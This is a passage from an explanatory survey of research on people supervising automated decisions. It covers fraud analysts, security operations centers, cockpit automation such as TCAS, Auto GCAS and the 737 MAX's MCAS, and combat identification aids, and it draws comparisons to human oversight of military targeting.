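In the 2021 experiment, half of the payments were fraudulent, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. With the score, analysts worked faster, but their accuracy fell to barely above chance. Explanations seemed to recover some of the lost accuracy, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

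Amarasinghe and colleagues used more payments per condition and the actual fraud rate among reviewed payments, which was 15%. They also let analysts escalate a payment to a senior colleague, as they normally would. This time the score raised accuracy by almost six percentage points and cut the average time by a third. Explanations slowed the analysts down without improving their decisions.

However, the score saved hardly any money. The researchers assumed that missing a fraud costs the merchant three times the payment's value, while blocking an honest customer costs 0.8 times its value, since some customers pay another way and most come back. With the score, analysts blocked fewer honest customers (12% instead of 19%), but they still caught only about half of the frauds. Lost revenue fell from 9.5% to 8.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

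Accuracy was a misleading measure here. Approving every payment under review would have been right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts in any condition. But if all payments were the same size, that rule would have lost about 13% of the possible revenue, while analysts with the score lost about 9%. Neither experiment tested a more serious alternative, letting the model decide these payments by itself at a well-chosen threshold, so they measure only whether the score helps analysts.

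Most of the time saved came from fewer escalations, which fell from 5.9% of payments to 2.2% when analysts saw the score. Amarasinghe and colleagues counted each escalation as ten extra minutes, so this drop accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved per payment.

The researchers think the realistic fraud rate in 2022 helps explain why their results differed from those of 2021. In 2021, analysts approved about three-quarters of the payments although half were fraudulent, as if they expected fraud to be as rare as usual. But the fraud rate cannot be the whole explanation, because if the 2021 error rates had applied to a sample with 15% fraud, the score would still have lowered accuracy, from about 77% to 72%. Chance may have contributed, since the 2021 comparison used only 200 payments per condition and its result was significant only by a lenient standard (p = 0.08). Practice may also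 have made the score look more helpful in 2022, because the analysts always worked without it first.

The explanations made analysts more confident. In 2022, they said they were sure of their decision 24% of the time with the score alone and 27% to 36% of the time when they also saw an explanation. But their decisions were no better, and explanations made of randomly chosen factors led to similar results.

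### Choosing between the model and a particular analyst

A fixed review band sends analysts the cases on which the model is unsure, even if the analysts are no better than the model on those cases. The "learning to defer" method also estimates how likely a person is to be right, and gives each case to the model or the person, whichever is more likely to decide it correctly. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to teams of analysts who can each handle a limited number of cases.

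Suppose three alerts arrive. Analysts A and B have time for one each, and the model must decide the other. The system estimates these chances of a correct decision:

| | Model | Analyst A | Analyst B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert 1 | 70% | 95% | 90% |
| Alert 2 | 60% | 90% | 65% |
| Alert 3 | 85% | 88% | 70% |

Analyst A is the best choice for every alert but can take only one. If the system assigns each alert in turn to the best decision-maker still available, A gets alert 1, B gets alert 2 and the model gets alert 3. On average, 2.45 of the three decisions will be right. Giving alert 1 to B and alert 2 to A raises this to 2.65, because B is nearly as good as A on alert 1 but much worse on alert 2. Alves and colleagues use software to find the best assignment for a whole batch, after weighting the estimates by how serious each kind of error is.

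They tested the method on applications for bank accounts, with nine analysts and a model sharing the alerts about equally. A missed fraud cost 1 and a wrongly rejected application cost 0.057, so a missed fraud was about 18 times as bad. The average costs per 100 alerts were:

| Who decided the alerts | Fewer alerts | More alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (reject every application) | 4.79 | 5.27 |
| Model alone | 4.58 | 4.01 |
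| Analysts and model, assigned at random | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Analysts and model, assigned by the new method | 3.4 | 3.2 |

Costs were 20% to 26% lower with the new method than with the model alone. Random assignment to analysts reduced costs by 13%, so at least half of the saving came from involving analysts at all.

But Alves and colleagues simulated the analysts' decisions with a formula, which they set so that analysts would on average do better than rejecting every application. With fewer alerts, the model was only slightly better than rejecting every application, so the researchers had largely assumed that people would be useful. The experiment shows that careful assignment helps if analysts are good at different cases, but it cannot show whether real analysts would improve on the model.

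Real training data for such a system is expensive because many versions need every analyst's answer to every case. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) tries to reduce the expense by consulting only some of the analysts. Alves and colleagues use a version that needs one analyst's answer per case. They also reject a common design in which the model specializes in the cases it won't pass to analysts, because such a model would do badly if analysts were suddenly unavailable. A weapon that used such a model would have the same problem if it lost contact with its operator.

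### Why a blocked payment hides whether the block was right

Learning to defer requires knowing which past decisions were correct, but fraud records show this for only some of them. If an analyst approves a fraudulent payment, the cardholder usually disputes it and the bank reverses the charge (a chargeback). If the analyst blocks a payment, nobody finds out whether it was fraudulent. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) describes this as a "selective labels" problem.

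*Doing good by fighting fraud* (2021) describes a three-month trial in which an app flagged 12,474 payments as suspicious and asked the customers to verify their payment method. The verification system passed 7,612 of the payments, and only 12 of those led to chargebacks. It blocked the other 4,862, but the researchers could not report how many of those blocks were mistakes because the app's owner did not share that data.

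The published results do not show how many of the 4,862 blocked payments were fraudulent. The system caught more than 99% of the fraud among the flagged payments if every blocked payment was fraudulent, but only 89% if 100 were, in which case it also blocked 4,762 legitimate payments.

The gap also affects later models, because developers often train them on past decisions and count every blocked payment as fraud. A new model can then learn to repeat the old model's false alarms.

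One partial remedy, described in *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026), is to compare decision-makers who handle similar cases but differ in strictness. The outcomes of cases that lenient reviewers accept help set limits on what would have happened in cases that strict reviewers reject. Lenders also try to infer how rejected applicants would have behaved from the behavior of those they accepted, but this works only under narrow conditions.

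*SR-Fraud* (2026) tested a fraud system that used estimated outcomes for blocked payments. The system detected 12.3 percentage points more fraud than a fixed model, compared with 15.0 points more when given the true outcomes. Estimates can therefore improve a general policy, but they do not show whether any particular block was right.

An armed force that recorded everyone it struck as a combatant would have the same problem, because its records would contain no false alarms. Accuracy calculated from them would look excellent, and any software trained on them would reproduce the mistakes.

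### Alert overload in security operations centers

A security operations center is a team that watches an organization's computer networks for attacks. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analyzed 115 million alerts from the center at a supercomputing facility in Illinois between 2018 and 2022. The center had nine members, and one monitoring tool alone produced 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day.

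Only 0.01% of the alerts were connected with successful attacks, but the rest were not all false alarms in the usual sense. At least 27% came from real attacks that failed. Another 49% were "benign triggers", in which the software correctly detected what it was looking for but the activity had a legitimate explanation. Four of the 11 successful attacks in the period could not have been detected from the alerts, however well the analysts had sorted them.

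People's contextual information helps most with benign triggers. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21. One interviewee had a customer that sold drop tables, apparently a kind of folding furniture. Each sale set off an alarm, because "drop table" is also a database command that attackers use. A person who knows the business can dismiss that alarm at once, but analysts do not always have such information. Another team investigated a surge of strange traffic that came from a new security tool nobody had told them about.

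The 99% in the title is one interviewee's estimate, and the researchers found that most of these alarms were benign triggers. In the survey, 18 of the 20 practitioners agreed that automated systems could not handle detection and early analysis alone. This is informed opinion, which the survey did not test.

The 2013 breach of the American retailer Target shows that a team can fail even when its software works. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, Target had recently installed a $1.6 million system to detect malicious software. The system detected the attackers' program and raised an alarm. Staff in Bangalore passed the alarm to colleagues in Minneapolis, who took no action. The attackers then stole customers' card data.

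The system could have deleted the program automatically, but Target's security staff had turned that feature off. In this case, the software alone might have done better than the team. But most centers avoid automatic responses because a false alarm could interrupt the business. We can't tell from one famous failure how many harmless files the feature would have deleted if it had been left on.

Understaffing can have a similar effect. When attackers broke into the network of the British outsourcing company Capita in 2023, its security system raised an alert within ten minutes. Capita took 58 hours to respond, against a target of one hour (ITPro, *Capita fined £14 million after it 'failed to ensure the security'*). The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that Capita's security operations center often had one analyst per shift.

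Analysts also disagree about which alerts deserve attention. In *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026), three analysts sorted alerts from the same queue. One escalated 62% of them, another 24% and the third 17%. The effect of adding a human to such a system could therefore depend heavily on who was on duty.

*Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) reports more encouraging results. The researchers showed 12 employees of a security center real alarms from their own workplace. The employees correctly judged whether an alarm was a true security problem in 83% of cases, but could rarely justify their answer correctly. This matters wherever human supervisors are supposed to give reasons that someone else can check, as well as make decisions.

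### Analysts with language models and automated triage

Language models could supply some of the missing context. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,090 questions that 45 security analysts asked a language model over ten months. The analysts mostly used it to make sense of what they were seeing and to gather context. CSIRO, the Australian research agency behind the work, reports in its *AI cybersecurity study* that they preferred evidence that supported their own decisions. The questions alone cannot show whether those decisions improved.

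Companies increasingly advertise security centers that run without people, but Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break*, found little research on how practitioners use such tools. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) introduces a test in which AI agents investigate alerts alone, searching a live monitoring system for evidence before deciding whether to escalate. Giving analysts the same alerts, with and without an agent's help, would make it possible to compare analysts, agents and teams of both, which most of this research doesn't do.

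One randomized trial allows that comparison, for the narrower task of sorting emails that employees have reported as phishing (messages that try to trick people into revealing passwords or opening harmful files). *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested a Microsoft product with 167 security analysts. The results need independent confirmation because Bono works for Microsoft and the analysis excluded another 13 participants for very low scores.

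The AI had correctly classified all 93 emails in the original collection. To see how analysts would respond to mistakes, Bono planted some by changing the AI's verdict and its written justification. Each analyst received 25 emails, five of them malicious. The AI missed one of the five and wrongly flagged one harmless email, which Bono says is close to the product's usual error rate.

Some analysts saw the AI's verdicts and others worked without AI. Their responses to each type of email imply the following averages for four ways of dividing the work:

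| Arrangement | Malicious emails found (of 5) | Harmless emails flagged (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst without AI | 4.1 | 7.1 |
| AI alone | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Analyst sees every email and the AI's verdict | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| Analyst sees only emails the AI flagged | 3.5 | 0.5 |

The AI alone found almost as many malicious emails as the analysts and raised far fewer false alarms. Analysts who saw every email along with the AI's verdict did better than analysts without AI. But they flagged about two more harmless emails than the AI alone and found almost no additional malicious ones.

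The analysts showed clear automation bias. When the AI wrongly labelled a malicious email harmless, analysts who saw that label missed the email 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts without AI. Wrongly labelling a harmless email malicious had a much smaller effect, which could be due to chance.

Microsoft's product uses the arrangement in the last row. It closes reports that the AI classifies as harmless, and analysts check the rest. Bono reports that this let analysts find up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, but about 83% of that gain came from skipping the emails the AI had cleared.

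Under this mix of triage and veto, analysts removed 46% of the wrong flags and 12% of the right ones. Because right flags were four times as common, analysts missed about one malicious email for each false alarm they avoided. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) shows the same trade-off in a simulation. When analysts reviewed every alert instead of only a few, false alarms fell from 12.6% to 0.7%, but detection also fell, from 97% to 89%, because the simulated analysts were set to recognize only 90% of real attacks.

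That tradeoff is a poor one for phishing, because a missed attack usually does more harm than a false alarm. If a wrongful strike is worse than a missed target, the same results would be a reason to keep the veto. But an AI with a stricter threshold might achieve a similar tradeoff without a person, and Bono's trial did not test one.

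## Aviation: pilots with automated warnings, advice and control

Security analysts can often spend several minutes on an alert, but pilots may have only seconds, so aircraft designers have had to decide how much to leave to the crew. Some cockpit systems warn of a problem and let pilots decide what to do. Others give instructions that pilots must obey at once, and a few take over the controls. Most of these systems follow fixed rules rather than learning from data, but pilots, like people who work with AI, still have to choose whether to follow the machine or overrule it.

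### Students with an imperfect warning system

Much of the early evidence on automation bias comes from simulator experiments that the psychologists Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues ran in the 1990s. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes one in which 80 students used a joystick to track a moving target while monitoring gauges and a map. Over eight short flights, they dealt with 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone.

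Half of the students had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid was right 88 times, stayed silent six times when the students needed to act, and gave a wrong instruction six times. The researchers warned the students that the aid could fail and told them that the gauges and map were always accurate. The results imply these average numbers of correct responses:

| Type of event | Aid alone | Students without aid | Students with aid |
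|---|---|---|---|
| Aid right (88) | 88 | 71.9 | 83.0 |
| Aid silent (6) | 0 | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| Aid wrong (6) | 0 | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| All events (100) | 88 | 83.7 | 88.7 |

Students with the aid did better than students without it, which is augmentation. They also scored 0.7 higher than the aid alone, but their scores varied too much to distinguish this lead from zero. They corrected 47% of the aid's errors and failed to carry out about 6% of its correct instructions. The ratio of these rates was about 8.3, just above the 7.3 needed to beat an aid that is right 88% of the time.

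Students with the aid could have done much better. They missed 41% of the six events that it failed to announce, while students without it missed only 3%. They also followed 65% of its six wrong instructions, although accurate instruments on the same screen showed that the instructions were wrong. If they had handled these 12 events as well as the unaided students did, they would have scored about 95. That is an upper limit, because the unaided students had no wrong instructions to resist.

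The students underestimated the aid, thinking on average that it announced 81% of events when it actually announced 94%. But those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for monitoring made more errors. As with the baggage screeners, the students' stated opinion of the aid was a poor guide to how much they relied on it.

Skitka's group tested several remedies on 144 more students, who worked alone or in pairs. Neither kind of error became less common when a second person watched the instruments, when students were told that they must verify every instruction, or when "Verify" was displayed beside each one. Explaining automation bias to students beforehand reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six, but they still missed as many unannounced events.

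A written test suggests why people follow wrong instructions. Skitka told 70 students to imagine that a computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other was failing. She also told them how reliable each source was, and they generally believed the more reliable one, with no overall preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had failed to check the gauges, rather than checking them and dismissing what they showed. If so, a display that puts conflicting evidence in front of people may help more than an order to verify. However, the students in the written test did not have to fly while they decided.

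### Professional pilots and a false engine fire

Professional pilots were vulnerable too. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes a simulated flight in which the cockpit display showed a false engine fire warning. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could reveal a fire, but nearly all the pilots shut down the engine anyway.

In a questionnaire afterward, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. Their answers weaken the argument that shutting it down was a sensible precaution because ignoring a real fire may be worse than losing a healthy engine. In a separate study, 25% of crews with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews whose equipment automatically sensed the aircraft's condition.

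The false fire warning shows that experienced pilots can follow an alert they would reject on reflection. It does not show whether pilots do better overall than a warning system alone, because the researchers chose an event on which the system was wrong, so an automatic shutdown would have made the same mistake.

In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. But the researchers' attempt to make pilots feel accountable did not significantly improve performance. The pattern may arise because conscientious pilots both feel more accountable and take more care. Telling an officer that they are accountable for a strike may therefore not be enough to make them check the software.

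### Collision warnings that pilots must obey

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) gives pilots less discretion. It exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft to track their distance and altitude. If another aircraft comes too close, TCAS issues a traffic alert, which helps the pilots look for it. If the danger grows, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, for example an instruction to climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two systems coordinate their instructions so that one crew climbs while the other descends.

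Guidance from IATA, the airlines' trade association, tells crews to respond immediately to collision-avoidance instructions. US rules allow exceptions when obeying would endanger the flight or when the pilots can clearly see the other aircraft and keep a safe distance. Otherwise, the pilot's main job is to carry out the instruction correctly.

On July 1, 2002, a DHL cargo aircraft and a Russian passenger aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after only one crew followed its TCAS instruction. The aircraft were approaching each other at the same altitude. An air traffic controller noticed the danger late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS instructed the Russian crew to climb and the DHL crew to descend. The DHL crew followed TCAS, but the Russian crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. The crash killed 71 people (Fortune, 2015).

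If both crews had obeyed TCAS, the aircraft would have moved apart. The controller's instruction might also have separated them if the DHL aircraft had stayed level. They collided because the controller and TCAS were both directing the crews, and the controller did not know what instructions TCAS had given. International rules now require pilots to follow TCAS even when a controller's instruction conflicts with it.

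Many pilots still do not follow collision-avoidance advisories correctly. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) used radar recordings from core European airspace to assess compliance for Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic management. According to FlightGlobal, crews were correctly following only 38% of first advisories after eight seconds. They had not followed nearly 24%, and in 33% of cases they were moving in the opposite direction. Compliance with some kinds of advisory improved when they lasted 12 seconds or longer. But correct compliance with instructions to begin climbing or descending never exceeded 30%, and about half of pilots did not reach the required vertical speed.

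An earlier Eurocontrol study, which Fortune describes, was less discouraging. About 25% of pilots failed to take the correct evasive action after a first warning, and 36% failed after a follow-up warning. None of those incidents led to an accident.

These figures do not show that crews made the flights less safe than TCAS alone would have. Radar shows how an aircraft moved but not why, and some pilots may have seen the other aircraft and had good reason not to comply. Eurocontrol acknowledged that its study was "not well placed" to measure the effect on safety. But moving opposite to the TCAS instruction is harder to defend, because the other crew may be following an instruction that depends on the first crew complying. Eurocontrol's *ACAS Bulletin 1* reports that such maneuvers reduced the safety benefit of TCAS in actual events.

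Airbus designed its A380 and A350 airliners to fly the maneuver automatically because pilots may react slowly or wrongly, according to 50 Sky Shades. Pilots no longer have to carry out the instruction themselves, but they can still override it by disconnecting the autopilot. An unnecessary climb, like an automatic baggage search, usually does little harm, whereas some air-defense crews have shot down friendly or civilian aircraft after misidentifying them.

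### When the F-16 takes control

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) goes further, because it is meant for pilots who may be unable to respond. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes a student who lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 G (eight times the force of gravity). The aircraft fell from over three miles to under 4,400 feet while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. With less than four seconds left before impact, the aircraft rolled upright, pulled into a 5 G climb and leveled off by itself.

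The system uses GPS and altitude data to predict the aircraft's path, then compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is likely, it first prompts the pilot to act. If the pilot does nothing, it takes control, rolls the aircraft upright and climbs. It hands control back once the aircraft is on a safe path, and a conscious pilot can override it.

Its designers ranked three requirements:

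1. Do no harm. The system must not put the aircraft or pilot in danger or exceed their limits.
2. Do not interfere. It must let pilots fly low, attack targets on the ground and fly in close formation.
3. Prevent collisions.

Preventing collisions comes last because fighter pilots often fly toward the ground on purpose. A system that intervened early would prevent more crashes but would also interrupt pilots who knew what they were doing. Auto GCAS therefore waits until "the last instant", in the words of the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). By then, a pilot in control should already have pulled up, so the system rarely has to overrule one. In testing that ended in 2010, it performed 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure.

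AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots in *Auto GCAS*. Both pilot counts exceed the ten lives the Air Force expected it to save over the F-16's remaining service life. AFRL also estimates that the system can prevent 98% of crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, which account for 75% of F-16 deaths.

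The US Navy also plans to install Auto GCAS on its Super Hornet and Growler jets, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*. In December 2026, NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* reported that Israel would soon install it on its F-16s.

The saves are good evidence that a pilot with Auto GCAS is safer than a pilot without it. They do not show whether the pair is safer than an aircraft that flies itself, because Auto GCAS controls the aircraft for only a few seconds and the pilot does everything else. Authority is also divided in the opposite way from supervised targeting, where a person can stop a machine's mistake. In the F-16, the machine can stop a person's mistake, and its only action is a cautious one. The closest equivalent in targeting would be software that blocked a strike on a known hospital,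 rather than software that chose whom to strike.

### The 737 MAX accidents

Automatic control can also cause an emergency. Boeing gave its 737 MAX airliner a system called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly during an otherwise normal flight.

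This happened on Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, which crashed and killed 346 people in total. The Lion Air pilots countered MCAS more than 20 times before they lost control. Boeing had not described the system in the pilots' manuals, and the cockpit gave them several conflicting warnings at once. The Ethiopian crew knew about the earlier crash and cut power to the motor that MCAS used, as Boeing advised. But they were flying too fast to turn the backup wheel by hand. When they restored power, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

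*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, uses Boeing's and Airbus's approaches to automation as a case study in automation bias. But the MAX crews tried to counteract MCAS and ran out of time, whereas automation bias means following a machine despite contrary evidence. Both crews would have done better without MCAS, which would also have crashed the aircraft on its own.

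Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognize the fault and respond within seconds, so it considered it acceptable to rely on one sensor. The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors, activates only once per event and cannot push the nose down harder than the pilots can pull it up. Supervised targeting has the same weakness if designers accept an unreliable system because an officer can stop it, but don't test whether the officer can do so in time.

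The day before the Lion Air crash, different pilots had the same fault on the same aircraft, switched off the motor and landed safely. Their maintenance report did not mention switching off the motor or describe all the warnings they received, and the next crew took off without knowing how they had dealt with the fault.

### The rescues that accident files leave out

That omission is an extreme case of a common problem. Investigators study accidents in detail, but airlines rarely record what pilots did to prevent them. In 2013, the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group, a panel of US regulators and industry experts, reviewed observers' reports from normal flights as well as accident and incident files. It found that aircraft malfunctions posed a threat on 20% of normal flights, and bad weather on almost 60%. Crews completed only one flight in ten exactly as they had first entered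 it in the flight computer.

Pilots' advocates have used the first of these figures to compare how often pilots handle malfunctions with how often accidents happen. *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), from the pilots' union ALPA, and *The Unintended Consequences of Focusing on Human Error*, a NASA poster by Holbrook and Null (2023), both use worldwide jet records from 2007 to 2016. There was one accident for about every 629,000 safe flights. If pilots dealt with a malfunction on 20% of those flights, they did so about 126,000 times per accident. Human error plays a part in up to 80% of accidents, and at 80% there would be about 157,000 interventions for every accident involving human error.

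ALPA says that pilots intervened "to keep flights safe" in each of these cases, but this does not mean that they prevented 157,000 accidents. Most malfunctions are minor, and pilots handle many of them with a checklist. Still, if more than one malfunction in 157,000 would have caused an accident without a pilot, pilots prevented more accidents than their errors contributed to. Comparing pilots with autonomy would require knowing how many of the malfunctions a well-designed machine would have mishandled, which cannot be determined from these observations.

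Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019), in *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, explain why such numbers are missing. Reporting systems collect accounts of errors and failures. The pilots and controllers they interviewed saw adapting to problems as part of the job, so they didn't think it was worth reporting. Computers can record an unusual maneuver but not the reason for it. For example, only 12.4% of more than ten million flights into 32 US airports fully followed the published arrival route and altitudes. The other crews may have been avoiding storms, following a controller's instructions or making mistakes.

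This gap can bias decisions about autonomy. Uber once argued that because pilot error was a leading cause of deaths, air taxis would be safest if they became fully autonomous as quickly as possible. Holbrook and colleagues object that crash statistics include people's mistakes but not their successes. An estimate of how safe an autonomous aircraft would be is therefore incomplete unless it accounts for the problems that pilots now solve. Fraud records have a similar gap for blocked payments.

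Auto GCAS shows that the bias can also favor automation. Investigators examine and count each automatic rescue, but not the times a pilot noticed the ground and pulled up. Poor statistics nearly ended the program. It had stalled in the 1990s, and when the Air Force physician Pete Mapes reviewed it in 2003, he found that the earlier analysis had counted accidents without the flying hours needed to calculate a rate. When he included those hours, he found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft came from pilots who reacted too slowly or could not react at all.

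Major emergencies show in more detail what people can do. *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation* (Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj, 2023) examines 14 accidents in which the crew prevented a worse outcome. In one, United Airlines Flight 232, the aircraft lost all hydraulic pressure to its control surfaces, and the crew steered by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines. The aircraft broke up on landing, but 184 of the 296 people aboard survived. In another, Qantas Flight 72, the flight computers pitched the aircraft down in response to false sensor data, much as MCAS did. The pilots regained control and landed.

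These cases show that people can solve problems that designers did not foresee, but not how often they do, because Sarter and colleagues selected accidents in which the crew had helped. Their study also covers emergencies with worse outcomes, including TransAsia Airways Flight 235, in which one engine lost power and the crew then shut down the working one.

Automation may also make future rescues harder. The PARC/CAST group found that in more than half of the accidents it reviewed, pilots had become peripheral to controlling the aircraft and were not ready to take over when necessary. In about a quarter, they were overconfident in the automation. Reliable automation also gives pilots little practice at handling rare failures. Airlines and trainers worried that pilots were losing their manual flying skills as a result, though few had direct evidence.

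### Removing one pilot

Airlines and manufacturers have considered reducing the crew before removing it entirely. Sarter and colleagues list several benefits of a second pilot, such as sharing the workload in an emergency, watching the instruments and taking over if the other pilot collapses. In Skitka's experiment, pairs of students were no better than individuals at catching the aid's errors, but the experiment tested only monitoring. Sarter and colleagues concluded that researchers needed more data on single-pilot flights.

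In 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published research on a more limited change, in which one pilot would fly alone during cruise while the other rested. It concluded that, with current cockpits, there was not enough evidence that this would be as safe as keeping two pilots at the controls. The risks included a lone pilot falling asleep or becoming incapacitated, and a resting pilot needing time to become fully alert. The research compared one pilot with two, so it does not show how either arrangement would compare with an airliner that flew itself.

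## Identifying military targets: experiments and wartime records

Combat identification means deciding whether a person, vehicle or aircraft is friendly, hostile or neutral. Armed forces have long wanted machines to help with it, partly because mistakes kill their own troops. In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire killed 35 Americans and wounded 72 (Kogler, 2003, *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*). Researchers have since tested identification aids on screens, in simulated strikes and on a live firing range. These experiments are closer to targeting than the studies in medicine or aviation, but most participants were students or members of the public, and no lives depended on their decisions.

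### Rifle-mounted aids

*Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009), a summary of Canadian defense research, describes a device that helps infantry identify friends. The device is mounted on a soldier's rifle and sends a laser signal toward a distant figure. A working transponder on a friend's helmet replies. If no reply comes, the figure could be an enemy, a civilian, or a friend whose transponder is missing or broken.

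The chance that a silent person is an enemy therefore depends on who else is in the area. Suppose a soldier meets 50 friends and 50 enemies, and 80% of the friends have working transponders. Ten friends and all 50 enemies fail to reply, so about 83% of the silent people are enemies. If the soldier instead meets 50 friends, 45 civilians and 5 enemies, 60 people still fail to reply, but only about 8% of them are enemies. A soldier who learned in the first setting to treat silent people as enemies would usually be wrong in the second.

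Kogler tested a simulated aid of this kind with live ammunition at the US Army Research Laboratory. Twelve military police fired M16 rifles at pop-up targets. Each run had ten hostile and five friendly targets, which differed only in camouflage pattern. The aid was always right in some runs and right 60% of the time in others. Tinted goggles made some runs darker. The aid's reliability and the darkness of the goggles both significantly affected how many friendly targets the shooters hit, but not how many hostile ones they missed. Using the aid did not noticeably slow them down. Twelve shooters are too few to give precise error rates. The range was also simpler than most battlefields, with a third of the targets friendly and no civilians.

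### When the aid is wrong

A larger experiment shows how the value of a person can depend on the quality of the aid. In *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2001) showed 91 college students 226 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post, and asked whether each one contained a camouflaged soldier. Some students worked alone, and others had an aid that was right about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time. Whichever aid they had, students over-relied on it ("misuse") more often than they under-relied on it ("disuse"), with average rates of 27% and 13%.

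If those rates mean that students went along with 27% of the aid's wrong answers and rejected 13% of its right ones, they imply these results:

| Aid alone | Student with aid |
|---|---|
| 60% correct | 81% correct |
| 75% correct | 84% correct |
| 90% correct | 86% correct |

Students using a poor aid would do much better than the aid alone, but with a good aid they would do worse than it would alone. The two would score the same when the aid was right about 85% of the time. This estimate is rough because it applies the average rates to all three aids, and people may well respond differently to a good aid than to a bad one. As in the baggage experiments and most laboratory studies of combat identification, the researchers set the aid's accuracy, so the score of the aid alone is known.

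A common rule of thumb is that aids help people when they are right more than about 70% of the time and hinder them when they are less reliable. Monfort (2017), in *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task*, warns that this figure averages widely varying studies and may not apply to identifying vehicles on a battlefield. It also concerns only augmentation, the point at which the machine starts to help the person, whereas the 85% estimate is the point at which the person stops helping the machine. If both figures held for the same task, a team would outperform both the person and the aid alone only when the aid's accuracy was between about 70% and 85%.

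### Telling people how reliable the aid is

People might do better if they knew how far to trust the aid. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands tested this with simulated rifle-mounted aids, in experiments that Bryant summarizes. They measured how readily participants shot at a figure after each kind of response from the aid, and compared this with the ideal readiness, which depends on the aid's accuracy, the share of figures that are enemies and how serious each kind of error is. People under-rely on the aid if their readiness to shoot changes too little after a response, and over-rely on it if their readiness changes too much.

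Participants struggled to work out the aid's reliability for themselves. When the researchers told them the true figure, they relied on the aid appropriately. In a later experiment, Neyedli and colleagues varied how the screen presented this information. Participants were better at telling friends from enemies when a symbol faded as the aid became less reliable. They also relied on the aid more appropriately when a single display combined its answer with its reliability than when the two appeared separately.

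This is one of the more encouraging findings about supervision, since a display is easier to change than a person. But an armed force would first need an accurate reliability figure to display. The experimenters knew how reliable their aid was because they had set its reliability themselves. In war, reliability could change whenever troops moved to a place with more civilians or worked with allies who lacked compatible transponders.

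A machine designed only to show where people are can also influence whether soldiers identify them as friends or enemies. In *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System*, Reiner, Hollands and Jamieson (2017) gave 28 soldiers a detector that highlighted human figures in a virtual environment and was more likely to detect one kind of target than the other. If a detector highlights enemies more often than friends, a highlighted figure is more likely to be hostile than the same figure would be without the highlight, and soldiers may come to use the highlight as a cue.

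### A robot that disagreed at random

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports much stronger signs of over-reliance in two simulated drone campaigns. (This Holbrook is a cognitive scientist in California, not the NASA researcher who studied pilots.) The participants had no military role. The first experiment used 135 undergraduates, who received course credit, and the second used 423 Americans, who were paid $4.50 to take part online.

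In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs for about two-thirds of a second each. A symbol on every photograph marked the people there as enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which one it had carried. After a robot gave its own answer, participants could change theirs, and they then chose whether to fire a missile. The robot's answer differed from theirs half the time, regardless of which was right.

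To make the decision feel serious, the researchers showed participants pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike. They also told participants that sparing enemies would lead to civilian deaths, so refusing to fire was not a safe choice.

| | Undergraduates | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Final answer correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
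| Changed the identification after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
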